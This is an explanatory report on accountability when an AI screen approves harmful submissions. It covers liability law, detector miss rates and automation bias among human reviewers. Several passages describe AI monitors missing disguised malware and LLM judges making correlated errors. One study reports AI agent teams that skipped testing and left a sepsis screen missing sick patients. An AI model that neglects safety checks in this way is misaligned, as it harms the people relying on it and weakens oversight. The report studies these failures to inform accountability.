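# Who Is Accountable When an AI Gatekeeper Approves Something Harmful

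## The parties to an automated approval and what accountability means

App stores, code repositories, advertising systems and many other online services check what people submit before anyone else can see, buy or run it. AI systems now do much of this checking. An AI gatekeeper, or "screen" for short, is an AI system whose approval lets a submission go ahead, whether or not a person also reviews it. Blocking something harmless wastes the submitter's time and money, while approving something harmful, called a false approval, can hurt people who had no part in the submission. The services' terms usually make users responsible for the result. Whether users stay responsible depends on contract law, on tort law (the law of compensation for harm outside contract), on the special protection that many countries give online platforms, and on how people behave once a machine has approved something.

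This report uses one invented example throughout. A software company runs a marketplace for plug-ins, small add-ons to its note-taking program. A developer uploads a plug-in that tidies up tables but also copies any passwords saved on the computer and sends them to a server abroad. The marketplace's AI screen examines the code and rates the plug-in safe. An employee sees the rating and publishes the plug-in with a badge that reads "Checked for safety". A bookkeeper at a dental practice installs it. Two weeks later, thieves use her password to get into the practice's records and copy the details of several thousand patients. Under the marketplace's terms of service, users are responsible for what they upload and what they install.

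### The parties

The developer is the submitter, who puts something forward for approval. The marketplace company is the operator, which runs the screen and acts on its decisions. If it licensed the model from an AI company, that company is the supplier, which probably knows a lot about how the model fails in general and nothing about this plug-in. The employee is the human reviewer. The bookkeeper is a relying user, someone who installs, buys, merges or believes a thing because it was approved. The patients are third parties. They never visited the marketplace or agreed to its terms, so whatever effect those terms have between the company and its customers, the patients made no bargain with anyone.

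These are roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the published documentation and contract terms of AI coding tools, including a product from Cursor that approves proposed changes to a customer's code as long as the estimated risk stays below a level the customer has chosen. The customer sets the threshold and relies on the verdicts, so it is both operator and relying user, while Cursor is the supplier. Cursor is arguably also partly an operator, because its agent issues the approvals.

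The word "user" in the marketplace's terms hides a bigger difference. It covers both the developer and the bookkeeper, and a single sentence makes each of them responsible for their own half of the transaction. The developer chose what to put in the plug-in, or at least had the chance to look, and hopes to earn money from it. The bookkeeper saw only a description, a few reviews and a badge. She has no practical way of reading the code, and the company tells her to judge the plug-in for herself even though it has already approved it. An argument may therefore justify holding submitters responsible for what they upload without justifying holding relying users responsible for what they install.

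### Four senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" has at least four meanings here, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them. Anything that contributed to the harm is causally responsible for it, as a storm can be for a flood. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which depends on what someone knew, what they should have found out and what they could have done about it. Legal liability is a duty that a court will enforce, usually to pay damages. It doesn't always require wrongdoing, and many people who deserve blame are not legally liable.

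Accountability is the hardest to define, partly because the word has such broad appeal. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition that scholars of governance now use widely. In his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it has an obligation to explain and defend what it did, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and it may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The obligation and the consequences can be formal or informal, so a ruined reputation counts as well as a fine. For Bovens, consequences must be possible but need not follow in a given case, because an actor who cannot face them is merely volunteering information.

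Accountability therefore requires more than publishing information. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite that gives a forum information to use. He separates it from accountability because openness to the public need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A marketplace that publishes yearly figures on how many plug-ins it removed is transparent, but it is accountable for those figures only if a regulator, court or customer can question them and the marketplace can face consequences for its answers.

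A small change to the example shows how the four senses differ. Suppose the developer is honest and didn't know that criminals had tampered with a free component she used in her plug-in. She is causally responsible, because the passwords would not have been stolen without her upload. She bears little moral blame. She is still liable on paper, because the terms make her responsible for whatever follows from what she uploads. The marketplace also closes her account with an automatic notice that gives no address for a reply. She has suffered a consequence, but nobody has held her to account in Bovens's sense, because nobody asked for her explanation or listened to it.

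Suppose the operator's managers had loosened the screen in the spring to clear a backlog, knowing that more bad plug-ins would get through. Most people would blame them more than her. Suppose they then publish a post about the incident, take no questions and rely on the terms to avoid paying. "Who is responsible?" has more than one true answer here, and the company's lawyers had already written one of them into the terms.

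Even a forum with real powers may struggle to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a decision within an organisation that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate, but courts and regulators often choose the organisation because they then don't have to identify the individuals responsible. This only partly solves the problem for a false approval, because several organisations are involved. One wrote the plug-in, another trained the model, and a third set the threshold and designed the badge, so each can blame the other two.

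### Why the AI cannot be the one who answers

The screen caused the false approval in the way a worn brake causes a crash, but the other three senses do not apply to it. It owns nothing, so it cannot pay. The law of the United States, the European Union and England gives it no legal personality, the standing to hold rights, owe duties and be sued, and an English legal statement on AI harms starts from the same position. The screen also does not fit Bovens's definition. A model can produce an explanation on request, which is somewhat like answering for a decision, and its engineers can retrain it or switch it off, which is somewhat like punishment. But the model has no obligation to anyone, and the operator retrains it as a repair, for the operator's own reasons.

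The law treats companies as persons even though they are not human. This works because a company has assets and representatives who can appear in court. A legislature could give an AI system both, but the money would still come from the people who funded it. Some philosophers think that autonomous systems create a "responsibility gap", in which no human meets the conditions for blame. If they are right, naming the AI system as the accountable party does not close that gap.

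The best-known attempt to treat software as responsible for its own actions failed in Canada, in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website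 and that the airline was responsible for all of the site's content.

Rivers also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked further, since he saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. That reasoning bears directly on the bookkeeper and her badge. But the decision carries little authority, because it was a small-claims ruling worth 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages and binds no court in the United States, the EU or England. It also leaves open the question that matters most in the marketplace, which is whether the right contract clause would have protected the airline. The tribunal did not have to decide this because Air Canada cited its contract terms as a defence but never produced them.

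The phrase about a separate legal entity was Rivers's own gloss on an argument that the airline did not explain. Later commentary has quoted it as Air Canada's words, including *AI and Liability*, a June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. The same essay reports that a German court had that month held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. It proposes that the law treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company that would be liable for a human writer's mistakes would also be liable for the software's. This rule is clear enough for the marketplace, because the operator deploys the screen. It is less helpful when one party builds and hosts a system and another tells it what to do.

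The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which includes companies. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one that accessed the computer.

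That left Perplexity and its customers. Amazon argued that it was Perplexity, whose servers receive screenshots of the page and send back instructions on how to navigate it. The judges decided it was the customer, because the browser on the customer's machine communicated directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did. They thought Amazon was unlikely to win on this point and lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to keep the assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

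Both rulings attribute a machine's act to a person or company, but to different parties. Air Canada answered for its chatbot, while the act of Perplexity's assistant belonged to the customer. The facts of the second case weigh against an operator using it to shift responsibility to users in general, because Perplexity's customer gave the assistant its task. The marketplace company set the screen to work and acted on its output, whereas the bookkeeper gave it no task and may not have known that it existed.

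The judges ruled only on "access" under the hacking statutes, on the record before them. They expressly did not address whether Perplexity could escape tort liability for the assistant's actions. Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers not to treat the decision as a safe harbour, because it depended on how this one product was built.

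### Advice, condition, assurance

How much anyone has to answer for also depends on how the approval is used. The marketplace uses the same verdict in three ways. The employee treats it as advice when deciding whether to publish the plug-in. The company requires an approval before it puts any plug-in on sale. It also uses the badge to assure strangers that the plug-in is safe.

If the AI screen only gives advice, the person who receives it still makes the decision, at least formally. The screen's approval can instead be a condition for sale. If approval is necessary but not sufficient, the employee also has to agree, so a false approval does harm only if she misses the problem too. If approval is sufficient, the plug-in goes on sale as soon as the screen passes it, and the operator has in effect agreed beforehand to accept whatever the screen accepts. No individual at the company then decides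 on this particular plug-in, though somebody did decide to set up the process this way.

Farrag and Saber found both kinds of check in the coding tools. They separate two questions that people often confuse: whether a check holds up the work until the check is done, and whether a person performs it. Cursor's Bugbot reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and flags faults, but it does not block anything. By default, GitHub, the largest host of shared code, will not run automated workflows on its coding agent's pull requests until someone with the right permissions clicks to approve. This check holds up the work and involves a person, but Farrag and Saber point out that it requires only a click, so someone can approve without reading. The approval step of Cursor's approving agent can block a merge only where the customer has turned on a rule that requires approvals, so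 the same approval can be a condition for merging in one project and only a comment in another.

In either case, the record of an approval contains little information. Farrag and Saber interpret it as showing only that a party with authority took an action the platform stores as an approval, not what that party understood. GitHub's audit log can mark an actor as an AI agent, but its documented fields for a submitted review don't include what the reviewer assessed. This matters for accountability in Bovens's sense because a forum that wants an explanation months later may find little more than a name and a time.

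An assurance differs from both advice and a condition in who receives it. The employee could have queried the screen's verdict, and the operator could have measured how often the screen goes wrong. The bookkeeper had only the three words on the badge, which did not tell her whether a person had read the code or whether the check covered password theft. Moffatt won by proving that a statement was inaccurate, that it was made without reasonable care, and that it was reasonable to rely on it. "Checked for safety" is much more clearly a statement of that sort than a bare listing is, although a store that advertises its screening gives some assurance even without a badge. The company used the badge to make people more willing to install, and under its terms the bookkeeper bears the risk of believing it.

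## How an AI screen comes to approve something harmful

The bookkeeper's plug-in received its badge after a series of steps, and a false approval can start at any of them. Different parties control different steps, so finding where an approval went wrong narrows down who could have prevented it.

### From upload to verdict

The developer decides what to upload and how to describe it, and a screen can examine only what it receives. If a plug-in downloads part of its code from elsewhere after installation, the screen never examines that part. The operator decides what developers must submit, such as full source code or proof of identity, so the developer isn't always the only cause of an incomplete submission.

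Software then turns the submission into something a model can assess. Many machine-learning screens use features, which are measurable properties of the submission. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for PyPI, the main public store of Python software packages. Its features include how often a package calls any of 215 functions that matter for security, such as those that open files or contact the network. Other screens put the material into a prompt for a language model. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes such a screen at ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills" (bundles of instructions and code that extend an AI agent). Three scanners examine each skill. A model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reads their results along with information about the skill's origin and rates the skill clean, suspicious or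 malicious.

The model cannot consider anything that this step leaves out. For *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave GitHub's AI reviewer a deliberately flawed Android app. The reviewer skipped the file that sets the app's permissions because the tool did not support that file type. Another Copilot feature found flaws in the same file when asked. The supplier or the operator controls this step, and customers may not be able to see it. CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub's marketplace, does not disclose its model, settings or intermediate reasoning, according to *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026).

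The screen next assigns a risk score, often a number between 0 and 1 that may not match a real probability. The score depends largely on how the supplier trained the model, though an operator can test scores against known cases before relying on them. The operator then sets a threshold, and the screen approves anything that scores below it. Some products, such as Cursor's approving agent, let the customer set the threshold. A language model that returns a word such as "suspicious" instead of a number also has a threshold in effect, because the wording of the prompt influences how much evidence the model needs before it uses that word.

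An AI screen can assess the evidence correctly and still give the wrong verdict. *PyFEX* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing what Python packages do when they run, reports eight cases in which a language model analysed the evidence correctly in its written reasoning but still entered "malicious" in the verdict field. Those were false alarms, but the same error in the other direction would approve a malicious package.

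Doubtful cases may go to a person, and the operator decides what happens to the submission in the meantime. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta gave special treatment to ads it sold through its biggest Chinese agencies (article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). When automated systems flagged one of these ads, it stayed live until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to an internal Meta document, the delay gave scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives".

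After publication, the operator decides whether to rescan updates and whether anyone reads complaints. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about messages from fraudsters, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The reports concerned messages rather than approved ads, but mishandling complaints in the same way can keep a bad plug-in on sale for months after the first victim reports it.

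### Four causes of a false approval

Sometimes the harm lies outside what the screen tests for. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its written policies. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and job ads from impostors posing as technology companies, violated the intent of the policies but not their wording. A classifier that applied those policies perfectly would have passed about 112 of the 146. *PyFEX* describes a similar problem. Its model did not count as malicious the tools that bombard other systems with guesses, even though the trace showed exactly what they did. Greater accuracy does not help in such cases, because someone, usually the operator, has to change the rule.

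In an ordinary classification error, the rule covers the harm and the submitter has hidden nothing, but the model gets it wrong. For example, the code that copies passwords may be in plain view in a plug-in, but the model rates it low risk because many honest plug-ins also read files and contact servers. The result can also change from one review to the next. Amro and Alalfi submitted one flawed program and got no comments, then requested another review and got seven. Every classifier makes some mistakes of this kind, so one mistake does not show that anyone behaved badly. What the operator knew about the error rate and did about it is better evidence of that.

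Some submitters deceive the screen by disguising the harm from the start. Koi Security investigated a browser extension that picked colours from web pages, as promised, but also hijacked the browser and tracked the user. It had a verified badge from Google, more than 800 reviews and a featured place in the store. It belonged to a group of 18 malicious extensions with 2.3 million users. In October 2026 Meta was using a new language model to find ads that look harmless but covertly lead to illegal content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights Child Sex Abuse Ads With AI* (2026).

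Others submit something harmless and change it later, so the operator's approval was correct at the time. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) reports on another Koi Security investigation, which covered browser extensions with over 4.3 million installations in total. The extensions worked normally while they gained users, then received malicious updates in mid-2024. Google had earlier validated one of them, Clean Master, as safe. The submitter is clearly to blame for this, but the operator decides whether an old approval covers a new version. If the operator leaves the badge up after an update that nobody screened, it is assuring users that the new version is safe without having checked it.

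The remaining cause is a threshold that the operator has set to let more through. Suppose the marketplace used to reject anything that scored above 0.5, and the managers raised the limit to 0.7 when they loosened the screen in the spring. If the plug-in scored 0.6, the model correctly rated it as suspicious, and it went on sale because the managers had raised the limit.

All four causes produce the same log entry. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the rules in force at the time, the exact version screened, the score and the threshold. If the version that stole the passwords differs from the version screened, the plug-in changed after approval. If the score falls between the old threshold and the new one, the managers' change let it through. The causes can also combine. For example, a looser threshold makes it easier for a disguise to bring the score low enough to pass.

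### What an approval is worth

Suppose the marketplace receives 100,000 plug-ins, of which 1% are harmful, and the screen rejects 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It then rejects 950 of the 1,000 harmful plug-ins and approves the other 50. It also rejects 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless plug-ins and approves the other 97,020. About one in 1,940 of the 97,070 approved plug-ins is therefore harmful.

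If p is the share of submissions that are harmful, m is the share of harmful submissions that the screen approves, and f is the share of harmless submissions that it rejects, then the harmful share of approved submissions is pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

A plug-in chosen at random from the uploads has a one in 100 chance of being harmful. Approval cuts that chance about nineteenfold, so the bookkeeper has reason to give the badge some weight. But if the screen has a 5% chance of missing each of the 1,000 harmful plug-ins, independently of the others, the chance that it catches them all is less than one in a billion billion. The operator can therefore be practically certain that it has approved some harmful plug-ins, even though it doesn't know which ones. The risk to each user is small, but if 200 people install each of the 50 harmful plug-ins the operator approved, 10,000 people have installed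 something harmful.

The share of approvals that are false depends heavily on the share of submissions that are harmful, which varies enormously between real services. Montaruli and colleagues counted 216 malicious releases among about 92,000 on PyPI in the spring of 2025, or roughly 0.24%. *MalGuard* (2025) found at least 113 malicious packages among 64,348 uploads over about five weeks the previous winter, a slightly lower rate that includes only packages its own detector flagged. If the invented screen worked at PyPI's rate, fewer than one approval in 8,000 would be false. At ClawHub, Koc and colleagues cite an audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. There, about one in 145 of the same screen's approvals would be false. The claim "Our AI catches 95% of threats" could be accurate in both places, but a user could learn very little from it about how likely an approved submission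 is to be harmful.

The example also shows why operators feel pressure to loosen a screen. The screen rejects 2,930 plug-ins, two-thirds of them harmless, and staff have to deal with complaints from honest submitters. PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Mistaken rejections also do damage. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes banned users who could often appeal only to more AI.

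### How often real screens miss

Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on the live PyPI feed for 37 days and counted its errors at several settings. The first three columns give their results, and the last is calculated from their counts. Before any screening, about one release in 425 was malicious.

| Maximum false-alarm rate | Harmless releases flagged | Malicious releases missed, of 216 | Malicious share of what passes |
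|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | 124 (57%) | 1 in 740 |
| 1% | 781 | 36 (17%) | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10% | 9,152 | 20 (9%) | 1 in 4,100 |
| 30% | 27,478 | 8 (4%) | 1 in 8,000 |

The model is identical in every row. PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, so the researchers chose the 0.1% setting for them, which produces about four alerts a day. At that setting the detector misses more than half of the malicious releases, so a release that passes is still more than half as likely to be malicious as an unscreened one. The true miss rates may be higher. The researchers drew their list of malicious packages from public databases and their own checks of what the detectors flagged, so a malicious package that nobody noticed counts as harmless.

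Their detector also performed much worse on live packages than in the laboratory. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught about 95% of malicious packages in a standard test collection but about 69% on the live feed in late 2024. An operator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected to miss one in 20 malicious packages but would have missed nearly one in three.

The ClawHub data cover 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. The marketplace's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 of them, and Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners with that verdict. VirusTotal, which combines around 70 antivirus engines with reputation services, failed to flag 27% of the 206. A scanner that checks for dangerous patterns in code and text failed to flag 87%, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector failed to flag 93%. SkillSpector checks mainly for skills that claim too much authority over an agent, so the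 harm in these skills was largely outside what it tests for. A language model produced the final verdicts using VirusTotal's results as input, which probably makes VirusTotal look better than it is. People have independently confirmed that some skills in the collection are malicious, but the researchers have not released those human labels, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the final screen misses malicious skills.

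AI code review did worst. Amro and Alalfi gave Copilot's reviewer seven collections of code containing hundreds of documented security flaws. It produced fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling or style. It reviewed 878 of the 898 files in a flawed copy of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and made no comments. They tested a preview version in early 2025, and the product and its models have changed since. *Archer* (2026) later tested Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, CodeRabbit and Greptile on known-buggy changes to compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions). The researchers read each report by hand and found that all four tools performed poorly. But finding compiler bugs is a demanding specialist task, and a tool that does it badly could still catch a good deal of ordinary malware.

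The same Reuters series includes only one advertising trial, which is not enough to estimate how often such ads are approved. A Reuters reporter placed ads promising a return of 10% a week, which compounds to over 14,000% a year. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users.

### Meta's 95% threshold

According to documents Reuters reviewed, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Below that level, an advertiser the systems still considered a likely scammer could keep buying ads but had to bid more for them. Fortune (2025) reported the same threshold but relied on Reuters for it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" and, in the replies Reuters printed, disputed several figures but not this one.

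The 95% here is the certainty Meta needs before it bans an advertiser, so a higher number makes the screen more lenient. In the marketplace example, a higher number meant a stricter screen, because the 95% was the share of harmful plug-ins caught. If Meta's scores are accurate, nine in ten of the advertisers that score 90% are fraudsters, and the rule bans none of them. Meta also removes individual scam ads, so an advertiser that avoids a ban may still have some ads removed.

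Choosing a threshold means judging how bad each kind of mistake is compared with the other. Let s be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, W the loss from banning an honest one, and M the loss from leaving a fraudster in place. If the only choice is to ban or do nothing, a ban is worthwhile when s × M is greater than (1 − s) × W, which happens when s is above W / (W + M). A threshold of 0.95 therefore makes sense only if a wrongful ban causes 19 times as much loss as leaving a fraudster active. Meta can also charge suspected fraudsters higher prices, so the real ratio is less clear. Stone said that tests after Meta introduced the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

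The 19 to 1 ratio is hard to believe as a measure of everyone's losses, but it is more plausible if W includes the operator's lost revenue and M leaves out most of what victims lose. The documents offer some support for that reading. According to them, the team that vetted suspect advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take action costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it was a hard limit, better detection alone would not have helped much, because the team could have reached it before acting against all the scammers it had identified. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the EU's preliminary findings of December 2026 call for better verification of advertisers and easier reporting.

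### Why a second AI check may add little

Running a second AI screen on whatever the first one approves could reduce the 50 false approvals. If the second also misses 5% of harmful plug-ins and its errors are independent of the first's, two or three of the 1,000 get past both. More could get through if the errors aren't independent, and the second model may well miss the same plug-ins as the first.

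*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this overlap in ten language models used as judges. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21 across pairs, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the judges always err together. Even with this seemingly small correlation, the ten judges gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n judges with correlation r. By the same formula, adding more judges at that correlation could never give more information than about 4.8 independent ones.

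With a correlation of 0.21, the marketplace's second screen misses about a quarter of the harmful plug-ins that the first one missed, instead of a twentieth. About 12 get past both. That is still far fewer than the 50 that get past the first screen, but around five times as many as the operator would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. The 0.21 comes from judging tasks, not malware, and submissions disguised to fool AI models could well produce a stronger correlation.

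Buying a better model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one kind to the other helped little.

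Security scanners seem to vary more. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh, and all five flagged the same skill in only 33 cases. But scanners can disagree because they look for different things, and one with a different purpose may catch very few additional cases of a particular harm. VirusTotal flagged 150 of ClawHub's 206 malicious skills. Adding the pattern scanner raised the total to 154, and adding SkillSpector raised it to 156.

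Splitting the work among several AI agents can make checking worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was itself a screen, and it made a false approval when it sent a sick patient home. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but they could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

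The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Each agent tended to keep to its own part of the job. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, 84% of the average gap disappeared. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were mostly smaller and the same behaviours explained them less well. All the models came from one company, and the agents were building software or writing business proposals, so the evidence about agents that screen submissions is indirect.

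Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work, much like adding more checkers, did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviews focused on safety. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before the work began.

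## What an approval does to human checking

A second AI model tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, but a person is also an imperfect second check, because people check less once a machine has done the checking. Psychologists have studied this effect since the early 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. In the marketplace case, the employee could have read the plug-in's code before she published it, and the bookkeeper could have asked her practice's IT contractor about it before she installed it. Neither did, probably in part because the screen had approved the plug-in.

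### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is when people pay less attention to checking because they expect an automated system to be right. Automation bias is when their decision follows the system's verdict despite other available evidence, or when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. An employee who stops opening the files of plug-ins rated "safe" is complacent even in a month when every plug-in is harmless, but this leads to a wrong decision only when a harmful plug-in gets that rating.

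*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention playing a central role in each. Both occurred in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias.

Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite better evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students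 without it responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

A false approval mostly leads to errors of omission. The screen raises no alarm, so the employee has no prompt to open the file that copies passwords. An approval can also lead to errors of commission, for example if she opens the file, notices the address of a server abroad, and publishes the plug-in anyway because it was rated safe. Most people would blame her more for that, since she had seen the evidence.

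### Why people check less

People with several tasks shift their attention to the ones no machine is doing. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. This shift can be a sensible use of time. If the employee also answers complaints from developers, rereading approved code leaves less time for those complaints, which nobody else will handle.

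Attention can also shift within a single task. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 professional developers to review small programs containing planted faults. The developers did some of the 72 reviews unaided, some starting from a review written by ChatGPT, and the rest starting from a review that listed every planted fault, which the researchers presented as automatic. Developers who started from a review concentrated on the places it mentioned, and they kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. ChatGPT's reviews helped them find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. If a review steers people towards what it mentions, a bare "safe" rating doesn't show the employee where to start looking.

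Trust also grows with every correct verdict. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers supervise an automated system while doing other tasks. Volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The marketplace's screen has constant reliability. About one in 1,940 of its approvals is false, so an employee who handles 20 approvals a day meets a harmful plug-in roughly once every 97 working days. Even if she reads every line, she will go months at a time finding that the screen was right and her reading was unnecessary. She also doesn't learn about the harmful plug-ins she misses until somebody complains.

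People often miss rare items even when they have no machine to trust. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from clutter about as well, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Reading code differs from searching a picture, so the same percentages may not apply. But a good screen makes harmful items rare for whoever checks next, so an employee may miss a larger share of them even without knowing about the screen.

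Time pressure makes this worse. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Developers who write code with AI produce more code for their colleagues to review. Of those asked, 42% said they more often felt pressure to review faster than they had before AI, and 13% said they felt it less often. Meanwhile, 47% said they more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests).

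Small differences in effort also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The marketplace company controls much of this effort through staffing and page design. If publishing a plug-in takes one click and rejecting it requires a written report, the company has made it easier to agree with the AI screen.

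The last cause is the belief that someone else has checked. The bookkeeper may assume that the employee read the code, the employee may assume that the screen examined it properly, and the engineers who tuned the screen may assume that the employee would catch whatever it missed. One of Newman's interviewees complained of colleagues who send out whatever an AI agent wrote and expect others "to be the checks and balances". Adding people does not necessarily help. When Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues later tested two-person crews, the crews missed unannounced problems as often as people working alone.

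Chains like this will probably become more common, because many of the 100 developers surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to filter code before a person looks at it. But a visible AI check can also make people more suspicious. Another of Newman's interviewees said that colleagues who see an AI review conclude that no human has looked. The marketplace's badge doesn't show the bookkeeper that software did the checking. A label reading "Scanned by software, not read by a person" might have made her more careful, but it would also have reduced plug-in sales.

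### Doctors, programmers and moderators

The best experiments come from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers and randomly assign who receives bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls an influential study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In that study, which predates most work on language models, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

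| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results show how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI and don't measure a real product's performance.

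In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice was free of errors, while the researchers had put deliberate mistakes into the other group's advice on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The 14-point difference probably understates the effect on a doctor who read bad advice, since half the cases had no planted error and some doctors never looked at the advice.

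The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what they achieved unaided.

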